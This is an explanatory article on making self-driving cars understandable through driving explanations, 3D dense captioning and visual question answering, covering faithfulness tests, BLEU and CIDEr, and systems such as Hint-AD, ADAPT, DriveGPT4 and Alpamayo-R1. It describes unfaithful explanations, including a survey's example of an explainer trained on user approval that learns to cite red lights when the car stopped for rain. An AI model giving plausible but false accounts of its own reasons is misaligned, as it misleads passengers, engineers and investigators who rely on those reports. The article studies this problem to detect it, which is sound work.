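# Driving explanation, 3D dense captioning and visual question answering as ways to understand self-driving cars

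## What a self-driving car computes and what it can be asked to say

A self-driving car turns readings from cameras and other sensors into steering, acceleration and braking many times a second. Neural networks now do much of this processing. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) describes these networks as black boxes because training sets millions of parameters, and people cannot understand a decision by reading them.

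Researchers have tried to make a self-driving car's decisions understandable by training models to state what the car is doing and why (driving explanation), to find and describe every object around the car (3D dense captioning), and to answer questions about the scene (visual question answering, or VQA). The text can be fluent and describe the street correctly, yet have nothing to do with why the car braked. The main question about all three tasks is therefore whether the text reflects what actually made the car act.

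Suppose a car is driving at about 30 km/h toward a marked crossing. A white van is stopped at the right-hand kerb. A pedestrian is waiting beside it to cross, and the car slows.

### From sensors to brakes

Cameras capture colour, edges and lighting, which help distinguish a pedestrian from a post, but they measure distance poorly. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, locates objects accurately, typically out to 50–150 metres. Radar reaches 200–300 metres and measures speed directly, but its returns are fewer and less precise. These figures come from *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a dataset of the same name. The dataset contains 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, five radars and one lidar and annotated with 3D boxes for 23 classes of object. Other researchers have since added driving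 explanations, object captions and question-answer pairs to these recordings.

In the traditional design, separate programs handle perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception turns the sensor readings into a list of objects and their positions, such as a van 12 metres ahead and a person standing a little beyond it. Prediction estimates where each will go, including the chance that the person steps into the road. The planner then chooses a trajectory, a series of positions the car should reach at set times over the next few seconds, and control converts it into brake pressure and steering angle. An engineer who wants to know why the car slowed can look at what passed from one program to the next, and can rule out the person as the reason if the object list doesn't include them.

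Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trace this design's drawbacks to the connections between its programs. Engineers may tune perception for detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and each hand-over loses sensor information. An end-to-end driving model avoids this because its developers train the whole network together to produce a trajectory or control commands. Early versions mapped a camera image straight to a steering angle. Hu (2023), in *Planning-Oriented Autonomous Driving*, judged direct prediction of the path inadequate for safety guarantees and interpretability, and the paper's UniAD system keeps perception, prediction and planning as recognisable parts of one network. Many current models also keep some internal structure, such as bird's-eye-view features, which map the surroundings as seen from above, but training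 shapes all of it toward the final trajectory.

This makes the model hard to interpret. The numbers passed between its parts only have to help produce a good path, so they need not represent "pedestrian" or "van". Guan and colleagues note that when such a model drives well, it may be unclear which component was responsible, and when it fails, the fault is harder to find than in a modular system. The model can also learn shortcuts from joint training. At the crossing, it could produce the same braking trajectory in response to the pedestrian, the van, the painted stripes, or the ego history, meaning the car's own recent positions and speeds. Ego history is a possible cue because a car that has begun to slow usually keeps slowing.

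Commercial systems do not divide neatly into the two designs. Understanding AI's newsletter article *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end architecture, and argues that Waymo's approach is much closer to Tesla's than people usually suppose. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a model that engineers can train end to end but that also produces explicit objects, attributes and road elements. However, in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, warns that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. An explicit object list helps an engineer check what the car detected, but it does not show how much weight the planner gave to each item.

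### Three kinds of output for one scene

*Hint-AD* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains one system on all three language tasks, and the formats it uses show roughly what each task would produce at the crossing.

| Task | Form of the output | Example for the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Driving explanation | A narration of the action and a reason for it | "The car is slowing down, because a pedestrian is waiting at the crossing." |
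| 3D dense captioning | A 3D box for each object, with a caption on its appearance, motion, surroundings and position relative to other things | Box 1: "White van, parked, at the right-hand kerb." Box 2: "Pedestrian in a dark coat, standing still, next to the van." |
| VQA | A short answer to a question about existence, number, type, status or comparison | "Is there a pedestrian near the van?" "Yes." "What is the pedestrian's status?" "Standing." |

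Only driving explanations address the car's decision. Captions and most answers describe the scene, so at best they show what the system detected, and only if the text is generated from the car's own perception. A separate captioning model given the same video can describe a pedestrian whom the car's network missed.

The source of the text matters just as much for explanations. Some are rationalizations, which a model generates from the scene and the action with no link to the planner's internal states. Developers produce aligned explanations by generating the text from those states or training it to match them. A driving VLA (vision-language-action model) produces a reasoning trace, a text about the scene and the decision, before it produces the trajectory.

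### Plausible and faithful explanations

The standard terms for judging explanations come from research on language models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. "Slowing because a pedestrian is waiting" is highly plausible at the crossing, but it is unfaithful if the network braked because of its ego history.

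Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Their ratings measure plausibility, and comparing explanations with reference answers written by people also biases an evaluation toward plausibility. Showing that users do better with explanations than without them does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to rely on it, although the highlighting never reflects how the system decided. Jacovi and Goldberg also regard complete faithfulness as practically unattainable, since any explanation simplifies, and ask researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs.

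Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, identify the same danger in driving models that describe the scene before acting. Such a model may describe it correctly but still output a poor trajectory, and its text may look like reasoning when a separate planner produced the action. Text can also improve driving without being faithful. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional when it leads to better decisions, and treat its faithfulness as a separate question.

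How much an unfaithful explanation costs depends on who receives it. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, list the people concerned and expect them to want different things:

- A passenger has no part in the driving and needs something short in everyday words. Even here a merely convincing sentence can do harm. Kuznietsov and colleagues want explanations to help users match their trust to what the car can really do, and a sentence about a pedestrian whom the planner ignored would raise trust for no good reason.
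- A safety driver may have to take over. At the crossing this person needs to know early whether the system has detected the pedestrian, and a well-phrased reason that arrives after the braking comes too late.
- Engineers want technical detail about what produced the braking. A car that brakes for vans will not reliably brake for a pedestrian who stands alone.
- Accident investigators may have nothing else to go on. Omeiza and colleagues cite the "Molly problem" of the International Telecommunication Union, in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl who is crossing alone and nobody sees it happen. A plausible but unfaithful account would send that investigation in the wrong direction.

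### Three tests of an explanation

Reading the sentence is not enough, so researchers use interventions, in which they change one thing, hold the rest fixed and look for an effect. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reports three separate tests, two of them interventions and one a direct comparison.

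To test whether a car's action depends on its stated reason, an experimenter can keep the camera images the same, replace "slow down, a pedestrian is waiting" with "the crossing is clear, keep your speed", and have the model compute the trajectory again. If the action depends on the text, the car should brake less. The test suits models that produce the text before the trajectory. A separate model that writes its sentence after the decision always fails, because changing the sentence cannot affect the braking.

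**Does the stated reason change when its cause disappears?** To test this, the experimenter erases the pedestrian from the images and reruns the whole model. The new text should no longer mention a pedestrian. The experimenter can also check whether the trajectory changes. In an example from Foutter and colleagues, a fallen tree blocks a car's way and the car changes lanes. If the tree was the reason, the car should drive straight on once the tree is erased.

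We can check whether the text describes the action taken without any editing. The positions in the trajectory should get closer together if the text describes the car slowing, and the path should end up on the left if the text describes the car moving left.

An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the car at the crossing brakes only because it was already braking, while the part of the model that writes the text does use the cameras. "Slowing for the pedestrian" describes the action correctly. It also passes the second test, because erasing the pedestrian changes the text to "slowing for the parked van". But when the experimenter replaces the explanation with "keep your speed", the trajectory doesn't change. The stated reason therefore had no influence on the braking, although a passenger could not have known that.

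A different model might follow its text but have learned in training that crossings usually come with pedestrians, so it writes "a pedestrian is waiting" wherever the images contain painted stripes. Editing that sentence stops the braking, so the model passes the first test. But erasing the pedestrian from the images doesn't change the sentence. The text affects the driving, but it attributes the braking to a pedestrian when the stripes are the cause. A third model could write "moving left to pass the van" and plan a path that bends right. Editing the text might still change its trajectory, so it could pass the first test and fail the third.

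Passing all three would still not prove full faithfulness. According to Foutter and colleagues, full faithfulness would require that the car plan a right turn if someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", and that the images have no other channel through which to restore the original plan. In the driving VLAs that Manalu and colleagues tested, the part that computes the trajectory has access to the scene as well as the text, so such a channel exists. Foutter and colleagues also point out that image, text and action can agree at every step even if the model computes the action without using the text.

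### Measuring how far a trajectory moved

Most of these experiments need to measure the difference between two trajectories, usually with displacement error. For two trajectories with positions at the same T moments, let d₁, d₂, …, d_T be the straight-line distances between the paired positions. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean of these distances, (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T) / T, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the last distance, d_T.

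Suppose a person once drove the approach to the crossing, which begins 17 metres ahead, and two models each plan the same three seconds. The figures give the distance travelled along the lane:

| Time | Recorded driver | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 7 m | 7 m | 7 m |
| 2 s | 12 m | 13 m | 11 m |
| 3 s | 15 m | 18 m | 12 m |

Model A is off by 0, 1 and 3 metres, so its ADE is 4/3, or about 1.33 metres, and its FDE is 3 metres. Model B has the same errors, but Model A has entered the crossing by the end and Model B has stayed well short of it. Displacement error measures distance from a reference, not safety. Manalu and colleagues use the same two formulas to compare a model's trajectory before and after an intervention. A large value then means that the intervention moved the plan a long way, for better or worse.

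Scoring a single predicted trajectory against a recording is an open-loop test. The model's plan has no effect on the next example, so even if the model brakes a little late, that example starts from where the human driver was. In a closed-loop test the model keeps driving in simulation, so braking late brings the car closer to the crossing and changes what the cameras show next. Guan and colleagues give several reasons why the two kinds of test produce different results. Open-loop scoring penalises safe alternatives to the recorded path and leaves out the reactions of other road users, while closed-loop results depend on the simulator and on the controller that follows the trajectory.

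Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, showed how misleading an open-loop score can be. They gave a small network the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle and driving command, but no camera images. On nuScenes, its planned positions were on average 0.35 metres from the recorded ones. The average error was 0.46 metres for UniAD and 0.37 for VAD, another end-to-end driving model, although both used camera images as well as the car's motion. Nearly three quarters of the nuScenes data is driving straight ahead, where carrying on as before is usually right. When the team gave VAD blank images, its planning hardly got worse, even though its perception collapsed.

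A model of that kind could score well on its trajectory at the crossing without using any information about the pedestrian, and also score well on a fluent sentence about the pedestrian. Manalu and colleagues object to the usual practice of grading text against reference answers and trajectories against recordings because good scores on both do not show that the text and the trajectory are related. A closed-loop test would check the driving better, but it would not show that they are related either.

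## Driving explanations written by a separate language model

The connections between the driving network and the writing network limit what an explanation can reflect and affect. A diagram of the system is enough to identify these limits, without any tests. A writing network that receives only the camera video has no information about the planner beyond the car's visible behaviour. If developers also feed it some of the planner's internal numbers, the text can reflect those too. The text cannot affect the driving unless a connection runs from it back to the planner.

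*A Survey of Explainable AI* (Gomes, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how a separate explainer can go wrong. In its example, a faulty driving network stops the car whenever it rains, and a second network explains the stops. Users prefer hearing that the car stopped for a red light rather than for rain. If their approval shapes the second network's training, it will learn to give red lights as the reason even when the car stopped for rain, and nothing in that training corrects the error.

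### BDD-X and the first aligned explanations

According to Ding and colleagues, *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) was the first attempt to tie the text to the driving network's internal state. Kim and colleagues called such explanations "introspective" (the aligned explanations of the previous section) and contrasted them with rationalizations.

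The training sentences came from BDD-X (Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation), a dataset of over 26,000 annotated actions in 6,984 dashcam videos of people driving, over 77 hours in all. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who knew US driving rules wrote the annotations. Each worker imagined being a driving instructor, marked when an action started and ended, and typed what the driver was doing in one box and why in another. For example, one worker typed that the car was changing to the left lane, and gave a school bus stopping ahead as the reason.

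The workers who wrote the BDD-X explanations were onlookers and could only infer the driver's reasons. Kim and colleagues concede that these reference sentences are themselves rationalizations, and that nobody can collect a true account of what a neural controller was "thinking". A network trained on BDD-X learns what an onlooker would say about a human driver, so any connection between its explanations and the controller has to come from the rest of the system's design.

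The controller in this system takes the last four camera frames, the car's speed and some other measurements, and outputs an acceleration and a change of course. Its first layers divide the image into a grid of 12 by 20 regions. An attention mechanism then gives each region a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The controller computes its output from the weighted sum, so a region with a weight near zero can hardly affect it.

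Kim and colleagues trained this controller, fixed its parameters, and then trained a second network to generate the sentences. This network always receives the controller's chosen acceleration and course, but the team tried three ways of giving it the images. Under strong alignment, it receives the image regions with the controller's own attention weights. Under weak alignment, it computes its own attention map, and training penalises it for departing from the controller's map. The rationalization version also computes its own map, but without this penalty.

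The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of weights differs from another. If the controller gives region i the weight cᵢ and the explanation network gives it eᵢ, the divergence is the sum over all regions of cᵢ × (ln cᵢ − ln eᵢ). Suppose the image of the crossing has only three regions:

| Region | Controller's weight | Explanation network's weight | Contribution to the divergence |
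|---|---|---|---|
| White van | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1) = 1.36 |
| Pedestrian | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) = −0.28 |
| Everything else | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The divergence totals about 1.08, but swapping the two maps would give 0.91. Kim and colleagues measure it from the controller's map, so the large penalty comes from the explanation network giving little weight to the van, which the controller weighted heavily. In their best version, they multiplied the divergence by 10 before adding it to the training loss. Because the controller is frozen, training can reduce the penalty only by moving the explanation network's weight toward the van. Even a perfect match would not ensure that the sentence contains the word "van", because the rest of the training still rewards matching what the onlookers wrote, and they may well have written "pedestrian".

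To compare the versions, the team asked human judges to rate sentences for 250 randomly chosen clips, and counted a sentence as correct if at least two of three judges said it was.

| Version | Reasons judged correct | Action descriptions judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalization | 64.0% | 92.8% |
| Strong alignment | 62.4% | 90.8% |
| Weak alignment | 66.0% | 93.5% |

Weak alignment beat the rationalizations by five clips out of 250, which could easily be chance. The judges knew nothing about the controller, so they were rating how plausible the explanations sounded. Strong alignment, the version tied most closely to the controller, did worst. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because the controller may attend to places where something important could appear, such as a spot where there might be a stop sign, which confuses the explanation network.

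The attention map is also weaker evidence about the controller than it looks. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a highly weighted region may have no causal effect on the output. An earlier filtering method, which they cite but did not apply, removed about 60% of the strongly highlighted pixels. The map also covers only the images, so if the controller kept braking because the speed reading showed the car already slowing, the map would not show this. The explanation network would still have to base its explanation on the scene.

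### What BLEU and CIDEr reward

Human ratings are slow to collect, so most comparisons between systems use automatic scores that measure how much a generated sentence overlaps with a reference sentence. BLEU-4 compares runs of one to four consecutive words. For each length, it calculates the share of the generated sentence's runs that also occur in the reference, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It lowers the score if the generated sentence is shorter than the reference.

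If the reference is "the car is moving into the left lane" and a system generates "the car is moving into the right lane", seven of the eight single words match, as do five of the seven pairs, four of the six triples and three of the five four-word runs. The product 7/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 × 3/5 is 1/4, and its fourth root gives a score of 0.71, or 71 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. The generated sentence gives the wrong direction, yet it scores more than twice the 32.4 that was the highest score Kim and colleagues reported for action descriptions from any version over the whole test set. "It changes lanes to the left" is correct but scores zero, because no run of four words matches the reference.

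CIDEr weights each run of words by how rare it is in the dataset. According to *CoC-VLA* (2025), a paper on a later driving model, the generated and reference sentences each become a vector of these weights, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Common words such as "the car is" then count for little, so swapping left and right lowers the score more than it does under BLEU. But CIDEr still treats a wrong "right" as an unmatched word, no worse than a harmless synonym. In work on BDD-X, CIDEr runs from 0 to 1,000, according to *Comparative study of adapting pre-trained models for driving behavior video captioning* (2026), so a score of 100 is far from perfect.

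People do not score highly either. When two workers annotated the same stretch of BDD-X video, their reasons scored 97.5 against each other, compared with 28.4 for reasons picked at random. Kim and colleagues also examined 165 clips for which both workers had described the action in identical words. On these clips, the two workers' reasons scored 200.7 against each other, while a reason taken from a different video with the same action description scored 136.7. A system that knew only what the car did, and nothing about the street, could therefore get about two thirds of the human score by giving a usual reason for that action.

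In the main automatic result of 2018, the reasons from the rationalization version scored 62.0 on CIDEr, against 66.1 for the best strongly aligned version and 69.5 for the best weakly aligned one. The controller's attention evidently helped the text match what onlookers mention. But the references contain no information about the controller, so the gain cannot show that the text reports the controller's reasons more accurately.

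Low scores are just as hard to interpret. In the *Comparative study*, Video-LLaVA, a general-purpose video model with no training on BDD-X, scored 0.02 on BLEU-4 and 1.6 on CIDEr when asked what the car was doing and why. The model may have been wrong about the driving, or it may only have used different words from the Mechanical Turk workers. *NARRATE* (2026), which introduces an Australian dataset of naturalistic driver explanations, reports that its best trained text generator scored only 0.036 on BLEU-4, here on a scale of 0 to 1. It notes that word overlap stays low even when the generated explanations are plausible, because several valid explanations can fit one event.

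### ADAPT's shared video encoder

*ADAPT* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) dropped the matching of attention maps and used the same video features for both tasks. One encoder processes 32 frames from the front camera. A text branch then generates the description and the reason, and a control branch estimates the car's speed and course. Training adds the two branches' errors together, so the encoder has to produce features useful for both.

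On BDD-X, the CIDEr score for reasons rose from 69.5 to 102.6. The same system scored 89.7 without the control branch, so joint training accounts for 12.9 points of the improvement, and the newer architecture probably accounts for most of the rest. Judges accepted 90.3% of the reasons, compared with 66.0% for weak alignment in 2018, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because Jin and colleagues showed their judges the correct action description along with each reason.

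Neither branch receives the other's output, and each can run without the other. The features from their shared encoder may well contain both the pedestrian at the crossing and the gradual slowing of the passing scenery, so the text branch could use the pedestrian while the control branch uses the scenery. ADAPT's control branch estimates the speed and course of a human-driven car during the frames the encoder has just processed, and does not plan anything. Jin and colleagues also built a version that turns live camera video into spoken explanations. It needs no connection to a planner, so it could run in any car and offer a reason for braking regardless of what the planner had computed.

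### Hint-AD

Ding and colleagues went much further in connecting the text to the planner. Hint-AD starts from a complete end-to-end driving model, either UniAD or VAD, and takes what that model computes at each stage as input for a language model. These inputs are tokens, meaning lists of numbers that the networks pass along:

- Bird's-eye-view tokens hold the map of the surroundings, a grid of 200 by 200 cells with 256 numbers in each.
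- There is one track token for each detected object, with its position and past path.
- A motion token for the same object holds its predicted future path.
- Planning tokens hold the positions of the car's own planned trajectory.

A language model cannot use these numbers directly, so a component called the token mixer converts them. It joins the track and motion tokens of each object, shrinks the map to a 3-by-3 grid, and condenses the varying number of objects into five tokens. It then adds a token for the car itself and the planned positions. The language model receives only this summary of the driving model's state, so its text cannot include information that the mixer leaves out.

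The language model is LLaMA-2-7B, which Meta trained on general text. Ding and colleagues keep its parameters fixed and insert small trainable parts, called adapters, into some of its layers. They found that adapters in every layer tended to overwhelm the driving information. Putting them only in layers near the beginning and the end raised the CIDEr score for explanations from 16.9 to 21.7.

Hint-AD differs most clearly from the earlier systems in its four alignment tasks. During training, the language model must state how many objects of each type the driving model has detected, where a given object is, how fast it is moving, and which positions the car plans to pass through. A program generates the correct answers from the driving model's own outputs, so if UniAD has missed the pedestrian, the correct count does not include the pedestrian.

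This training helped considerably. Ding and colleagues compared Hint-UniAD, the version built on UniAD, with a variant that received no intermediate outputs. The object positions stated by the variant differed from those UniAD had computed by an average of 10.01 (presumably metres), compared with 1.22 for Hint-UniAD. For the car's own planned position two seconds ahead, the average error fell from 10.12 to 2.98. An error of three metres is still large at the crossing, where it could be the difference between a plan to stop short and a plan to drive onto the stripes.

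Ding and colleagues collected a separate dataset, Nu-X, to train the language model to write explanations. Five annotators spent 126 hours on 850 nuScenes videos, noting what the car did and the possible reasons. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that takes images as well as text, then produced varied wordings for 34,000 individual frames, and people checked the results. As in BDD-X, the reasons are an onlooker's account of the recorded drive. The alignment tasks train the language model to report UniAD's state, but Nu-X trains it to give the reason a person would infer for what the recorded driver did, even when UniAD planned something different.

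Ding and colleagues tested how well Hint-AD explains driving, writes captions for the TOD3Cap dataset, answers questions from NuScenes-QA, and predicts a short driving command such as "turn right and keep speed". They also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google, on the same tasks, giving them camera images and six worked examples but no access to a planner.

| Task and measure | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | Best other trained system | Hint-UniAD | Hint-VAD |
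|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving explanation (CIDEr) | 19.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| 3D dense captioning (CIDEr) | 160.8 | 169.7 | 120.3 | 342.6 | 263.7 |
| VQA (accuracy, %) | 37.1 | 35.4 | 49.9 | 50.4 | 50.5 |
| Driving command (accuracy, %) | 75.4 | 80.9 | 81.1 | 83.0 | 82.3 |

VQA improved by 0.6 percentage points, from 49.9% to 50.5%. The paper's introduction gives this as 1.2%, which is the relative gain. Captions improved by far the most, as one might expect, since they describe positions and movements. The advantage on explanations is modest. GPT-4o, with no information about what UniAD or VAD had planned, came within 3.4 points of Hint-VAD and beat every other trained system on this measure.

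Ding and colleagues also withheld tokens from the language model to test how much each type contributed to its output. Withholding the planned trajectory lowered Hint-UniAD's CIDEr score for explanations only from 21.7 to 20.8, but it lowered Hint-VAD's from 22.4 to 18.8. Withholding the predicted movements of other road users raised Hint-UniAD's score to 22.3. At least for Hint-UniAD, then, the language model could produce explanations of nearly the same quality, as measured by CIDEr, without receiving the driving decision it was explaining.

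### Access to the planner's state

Ding and colleagues train the driving model first, then freeze it and train only the token mixer and the adapters. Adding the language part therefore cannot make the driving worse, but the text cannot influence the trajectory either. This is why Hint-AD fails the test in which an experimenter edits the stated reason. On one consumer graphics card, Hint-UniAD's driving model finishes in 0.27 seconds, and the language model takes another 0.62 seconds to write its text.

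Hint-AD does better on the other two tests from the previous section. When an experimenter erases the pedestrian from the images, the pedestrian's track token should disappear and the text should change, but a captioning model with no link to the planner could also change its text. Hint-AD has a real advantage in describing the action correctly, because its language model has access to the planned trajectory and does not have to infer from the video what the car is about to do.

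Access to the internal states does not show which of them affected the planner's output. If UniAD detects the pedestrian, a track token for the pedestrian exists whether or not the planner uses it. The earlier experiments withheld tokens from the language model, so they show what the text depended on. To learn whether the braking depended on the pedestrian, an experimenter would have to delete the pedestrian's token from the planner's input and compute the trajectory again.

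Li and colleagues found that VAD planned almost as well with blank images, even though its perception had collapsed. Hint-VAD is built on VAD. If its planner relies as heavily on the car's own motion, the language model may accurately report a tracked pedestrian and a correct plan to slow down, but say the car is slowing because of the pedestrian when the pedestrian had no effect on the plan.

Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeing Is Not Steering* that a model given an informative input does not necessarily rely on it. In their experiments, a vision-language model wrote facts about each scene, such as the colour of the traffic light and the free distance ahead, to assist a frozen planner called Drive-JEPA. Two trained components that received these facts showed no detectable benefit from them. The team then tried a fixed rule that discards or shortens any candidate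 path contradicting a stated fact. With this rule, the text does affect the driving, and an engineer can trace every change to the fact that caused it.

The rule raised the driving score by 2.4 points on a set of hard test scenes. It scored 2.0 points higher than a control that altered the same frames without consulting any facts, but this difference was statistically uncertain. The facts were also often wrong. On real images, the vision-language model missed about a third of the red lights. The rule also explains only its own interventions, so when the planner's preferred path passes the check, the reasons for that preference remain unclear. CW-Net, which engineers have tried on the road, instead ties its explanations to concepts inside the planner.

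### Systems and tests since 2024

Newer systems have beaten Hint-AD's scores, partly by no longer keeping the driving model frozen. *ALN-P3* (Ma, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) reused Hint-AD's basic design with VAD but trained the driving model as well. Additional training terms pull each object's features toward its human-written caption, and the representation of the planned trajectory toward that of the text. The CIDEr score on Nu-X rose from Hint-VAD's 22.4 to 28.6, and accuracy on NuScenes-QA from 50.5% to 52.9%. The captioning score of 341.9 was well above Hint-VAD's but no better than Hint-UniAD's. The average collision rate of the planned trajectories in open-loop tests also fell, from 0.22% for VAD alone to 0.16%.

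Training the language model and the driving model together lets language affect the driving model, but the planner still does not use the text once the car is on the road. This joint training should make the text and the trajectory agree more often, though agreement alone does not make an explanation faithful. *LMAD* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets developers either freeze the driving model or use errors in the text to adjust it. It reached 51.8% on NuScenes-QA.

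The datasets and scores have changed less than the systems. *X-Blocks* (2026), a study of how people phrase driving explanations, still describes BDD-X as a benchmark in the field. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, lists BLEU, ROUGE (another overlap score) and CIDEr as common measures, along with human preference and checks of whether a rationale is consistent. In some newer training data, a language model writes the reasons. *WorldVLM* (2026) used one to write an action and a justification for nuScenes scenes from existing instructions and question-answer pairs, so the reference text is even further removed from the person who drove the car.

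*CausalDriveBench* (2026) tests driving models with questions about causes in the scene, many of them yes-or-no or multiple-choice, and uses a language model to grade the reasoning. Because answers aren't scored by word overlap, one that confuses left with right can get no marks. Thirteen models averaged 52.5%. However, a model can correctly answer a question about an object in the scene even if that object had no effect on its planner's output.

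*SafeAuto* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) changed the order of the outputs. On BDD-X, one model describes the action, then gives the reason, and only then predicts the speed and course. Its action descriptions scored 28% higher on CIDEr than those of the best earlier system. More importantly for faithfulness, the model uses the description and reason as inputs when it predicts the speed and course, so it is at least possible for the stated reason to affect the driving.

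## Driving models that write their reasons before the planned path

SafeAuto generates a reason before it predicts the car's speed and course. Driving VLAs similarly generate their reasoning before predicting a whole trajectory, and the planner usually receives that reasoning as one of its inputs. Hint-AD's planner doesn't receive the generated text. Even a planner that does may make little use of it.

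### What the order permits

Let x stand for everything the model receives: camera images, ego history and usually a text prompt. Manalu and colleagues describe two steps. The model first draws a reasoning trace c from p(c | x), the probabilities of the different traces it might write for that input. It then draws a trajectory a from p(a | c, x). The probability of getting a particular trace with a particular trajectory is the product of the two:

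p(c, a | x) = p(c | x) × p(a | c, x)

The equation is a general rule of probability, so it does not establish that the trace affects the trajectory. It would also hold for a sentence that a second network wrote after the car had braked. A driving VLA computes the trace before the trajectory, so the trace can influence the trajectory. But if p(a | c, x) = p(a | x) for every trace c, the model would plan the same way regardless of the text.

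Suppose two models at the crossing write the same two traces equally often:

| Reasoning trace | How often both models write it | Model A brakes | Model B brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slow down, a pedestrian is waiting" | 90% | 98% | 90% |
| "The crossing is clear, keep your speed" | 10% | 18% | 90% |

Model A brakes in 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 90% of runs, and so does Model B, but Model A's braking depends heavily on its text and Model B's doesn't depend on it at all. If both models always wrote the first trace, recorded drives wouldn't show how either behaves after the second, so an experimenter would have to supply the second trace.

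### DriveGPT4

*DriveGPT4* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is an early model of this general type. It is built on the language model LLaMA 2, takes short clips from a front camera, and was trained to answer questions and to predict the car's next speed and turning angle. It outputs the predicted numbers as ordinary text, in the same way as its answers.

About 16,000 of the driving examples used to train DriveGPT4 came from BDD-X. ChatGPT generated another 40,000 from the BDD-X sentences, the recorded speeds and steering, and a list of objects from a detection program. It did not have access to the videos, so much of what DriveGPT4 learned about explaining came from text written by a model that had to infer what the street looked like.

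In one published example, a user asks DriveGPT4 what the car is doing, then why, and finally what its speed will be. DriveGPT4 answers that the car is slowing to a stop because the light ahead has turned red, and predicts a speed of 2.09 metres per second. The earlier answers could have influenced this prediction, but the user had included the current speed, 2.15 metres per second, in the first question, and copying it would have produced nearly the same number.

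### How NVIDIA labelled the Chain of Causation

The chip company NVIDIA designed Alpamayo-R1, later called Alpamayo 1, so that its written reasoning would affect the path it plans. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) argues that a reasoning trace should link evidence in the scene to a concrete decision, and that this decision should directly condition the trajectory. It finds three faults in earlier training data. Some traces only advise caution, without naming an action. Some cite details, such as sunny weather, that don't explain the decision. Others give causes that the driver could not have known about, because the annotator had seen what happened later in the clip.

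NVIDIA's remedy is a labelling scheme called Chain of Causation. Annotators choose from a fixed list of 15 decisions, seven about speed (such as yielding) and eight about steering (such as changing lanes), and can pick at most one of each kind. They also have to pick the right moment, which for a car that slows for a pedestrian is half a second before the braking starts.

Annotators then work in two stages. They first watch only the two seconds before that moment and mark whatever might influence the decision. At the crossing they would probably mark the pedestrian and perhaps the van. Next they watch the following six seconds, select the decision the driver made, and write a sentence that uses only causes from the first stage. The checking rules give priority to the immediate cause, so annotators write that a car in a queue stops for the car in front, not for the red light further on.

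The full dataset has 700,000 video segments. People label or verify roughly a tenth of the data, and models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 label the rest by a similar procedure. To check quality, NVIDIA had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about the decision, the causes and the link between them. Its answers agreed with human ones 92% of the time. The structured traces scored 132.8% higher on causal relationships than free-form ones. GPT-5 was partly evaluating the kind of labels it produces, although its agreement with people makes this less worrying.

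The scheme improves on BDD-X by keeping impossible causes out of the training data. But the reasons still come from an observer rather than the driver, and that observer is now usually GPT-5 or a similar model.

### From the trace to the trajectory

Alpamayo-R1's language backbone is Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA trained on 3.7 million question-answer examples about the physical world. It receives the images and the car's past motion and generates the reasoning trace one token at a time. A smaller network, the action expert, then computes the path as an acceleration and a curvature for each of 64 steps of 0.1 seconds. A simple model of vehicle motion converts these values into positions.

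The action expert uses flow matching, a method closely related to the diffusion models that generate images. During training it receives a mixture of the recorded controls a and random noise ε:

aₜ = t × a + (1 − t) × ε

Here t runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise), and the network learns to output the difference a − ε. For a single control value, if the driver braked at −2 m/s² and the noise was 1, the mixture at t = 0.5 is −0.5 and the correct output is −3. On the road there is no recorded value to mix in, so the network starts with pure noise and adds a tenth of its output at each of ten steps. If it starts from 1 and outputs −3 each time, it moves by −0.3 per step and ends at −2. Different noise can lead to different paths, which is useful where a driver could reasonably wait behind an obstacle or go round it.

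At every step, the action expert can use the numbers that the backbone has stored for all earlier tokens. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes a sequence of images, ego history and prompt, followed by the trace. The action expert therefore receives the sentence about the pedestrian along with the pixels that show the pedestrian and the record of the car already slowing, and any of the three could produce the braking.

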